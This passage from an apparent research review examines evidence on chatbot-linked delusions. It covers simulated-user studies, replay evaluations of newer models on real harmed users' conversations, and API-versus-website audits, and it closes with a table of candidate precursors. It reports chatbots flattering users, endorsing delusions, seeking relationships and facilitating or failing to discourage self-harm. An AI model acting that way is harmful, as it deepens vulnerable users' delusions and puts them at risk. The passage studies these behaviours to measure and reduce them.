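or one admission in every 44 such trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, researchers would need about 65 admissions. That would take roughly 1.9 million participants, half of them with the more dangerous chatbot.

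No ethics committee would allow such a trial anyway, because it would assign people to a chatbot that researchers expect to make some of them psychotic. Researchers could test a change they expect to make a chatbot safer, but that trial would need about as many people.

A mild outcome can stand in for a severe one only if both have the same causes. A chatbot might make a thousand people slightly lonelier without making any of them delusional. It might also leave average well-being unchanged while harming one person in ten thousand, and a trial with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss that harm.

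### Simulated users

Researchers can study dangerous conversations without endangering anyone by having a language model play the user. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. The 1,166 people in one group had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. The 18,596 people in the comparison group came from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. The researchers put people with similar activity and writing style into the same stratum, then compared the two groups within each stratum.

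A small OpenAI model read five of a person's posts and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with one of three chatbot models. A classifier then gave the language a delusion score from 0 to 1. For simulated users from the first group, the score rose by an average of 0.018 to 0.021 per turn, depending on the chatbot. In the comparison group, it fell by 0.012 to 0.014 per turn.

The size of these changes is uncertain. The paper reports a fall of 0.018 for the comparison group in one place, but much smaller falls for individual topics. The first group's rise can't have been steady. With GPT-5, its average score was 0.75, and a straight line with that average and a slope of 0.021 would end at about 1.10, above the maximum possible score.

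A rising score may also mean only that a simulated user is returning to the subject of the posts it imitates. The researchers trained the classifier to tell posts in the first group's forums from posts in other forums, and the simulated users imitated posts from the same forums. Several of the forums concern depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but often know that the feeling is not literally true. Some of the comparison conversations came from existing collections of real chats, so the groups differed in more than their posting history.

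A second experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Before each reply, the researchers told the chatbot the user's current delusion score. With that information, the first group's scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn, whereas they had risen without it. The simulated users had the same histories in both versions, so the difference must come from how the chatbot responded. A chatbot's replies can therefore change whether delusion scores rise or fall, at least when the user is a language model.

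Other simulations involve different tradeoffs. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave fifteen models the same 30 scripted messages from a user who gradually becomes psychotic. Because the script is fixed, any difference between the conversations comes from the models, but the user can't react to their replies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on reported cases, including several deaths. This makes them closer to real events, but biased toward the dramatic cases that the press prefers to cover.

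Aquilina and colleagues found a low rate of referrals to help in delusional conversations. Fewer mentions of danger can't explain this, because words about suicide and other serious harm were slightly more common in those conversations than in ones about distress alone.

### Replaying real conversations to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used real messages instead of a simulated user. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most of them close to 20 messages long, from 18 of the harmed users. After each user message, they gave a newer model the conversation so far and asked it for the next reply. They then restored the original chatbot's reply before moving on, so every model received the same history.

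All the models tested showed less delusional, sycophantic and relationship-seeking behaviour than the original chatbots. However, a fair test would compare the newer models with GPT-4o replayed in the same way, not with the replies in the logs.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relationship-seeking | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
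| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitates harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | below 1% |

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when the conversations were replayed. The researchers had chosen these stretches because the replies were bad, and chatbot replies are partly random, so a new attempt will usually look better. The live version of ChatGPT also had standing instructions and sometimes memories of earlier conversations, and their absence from the replay may also have made a difference. About half of the apparent improvement in delusional behaviour from the original replies to GPT-5.4's occurs without any change of model. The other half, from 50.3% in GPT-4o's new replies to 15.6% in GPT-5.4's, is still a large improvement.

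Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o had a higher rate of delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, at 50.3% against 32.3%. Among Anthropic's models, relationship-seeking behaviour rose from 13.6% in the small Haiku 4.5 to 27.0% in the larger and newer Opus 4.7. Having a model reason for longer before it replied made little difference. (Most of these models now have successors.)

A model can also do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model, at 9.9%, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Qwen3.5-9B would have looked like the safest choice for a user in crisis if the models had been scored only on sycophancy.

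With 100 more messages of earlier conversation, relationship-seeking replies became about 6 percentage points more common and delusional replies about 4 points more common, while replies that discouraged harm became about 4 points less common. These estimates adjust for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Sycophancy and the facilitation of harm showed no clear change. The results give some support for treating long conversations as a candidate precursor because they suggest one way length could matter, but they don't show that users' health changed.

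The replay also can't show how a conversation with a newer model would have gone, because the users wrote their messages in response to the original chatbot. A user whose chatbot had objected at the start might never have written the later messages. Replaying the logs of unharmed users would show whether models respond differently to those than to the logs of harmed users.

### The chat interface and programming access

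Most tests reach a model through an API, which lets software send it messages directly. Ordinary users talk to ChatGPT through its website or app, where OpenAI may add instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether the API and ChatGPT give the same results. At Princeton, they ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a language model playing a user who had conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, and two people graded each reply.

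OpenAI describes the API versions as the models behind the website, but the API and website versions behaved differently. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. It also referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 differed less, and it behaved somewhat worse on the website. Testing through the API can therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is.

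On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mainly near the start of conversations and GPT-5 mainly near the end, when the user's beliefs had usually escalated.

The most troubling result for epidemiology is how quickly a model's behaviour can change. The researchers compared their API tests from October 2025 with an August benchmark that used the same opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, but by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o changed little, so a general change in the testing method is an unlikely explanation. Each model had only 14 conversations, so chance may have affected the size of the reversal. Even so, investigators who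 match cases and controls on model version should also match on date, because two people who used "GPT-5" a few weeks apart may not have had the same chatbot.

The audit used temporary chats without memory. Its graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours), but the main results did not depend on who graded. The simulated user was not always believable. In one conversation, it told ChatGPT that it had called a crisis line, was in an ambulance and had arrived at the hospital, while chatting as if no time had passed.

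### The evidence for each candidate precursor

The table lists the candidate precursors from harmed users' logs and interviews alongside these findings. "None" means none of the studies above tested the pattern in that way. No entry comes from a study that compared people who suffered severe harm with people who did not.

| Candidate precursor | Ordinary users | Randomised trials | Chatbots tested without real users |
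|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and grand significance | Anthropic found emphatic validation in some of the most worrying conversations, but measured no harm | None | GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o on the website; no clear effect of longer histories |
| Endorsement of implausible beliefs | Severe potential to distort reality in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations; outcomes unknown | None | Less common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o; simulated users' delusion scores rose or fell depending on the chatbot's instructions |
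| Romantic or companionship use | Lower well-being on all three measures, but direction unclear; romance in 68.0% of donated sessions | Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment; no discernible benefit to health | Relationship-seeking replies more common after longer histories |
| Heavy use and long conversations | Higher well-being with intensive use in the survey, no clear link in donated chats; more dependence among very heavy ChatGPT users | Heavy users lonelier, but researchers did not assign the amount of use | Longer histories made delusional replies more common and discouragement of harm less common |
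| Isolation | People with fewer close contacts sought companionship more often; no evidence that isolation changed its link with well-being | Mixed effects of voice and topic on loneliness | None |
| Confiding in the chatbot | Lower well-being among companionship users on one measure, no clear link on another | Personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence | None |
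| Failure to discourage self-harm | None | None | More common after longer histories; large differences between models |
| Claims of sentience | None | None | No separate result |
| Dismissal of counterevidence | None | None | No separate result |
| Shift from practical to personal use | None | None | None |
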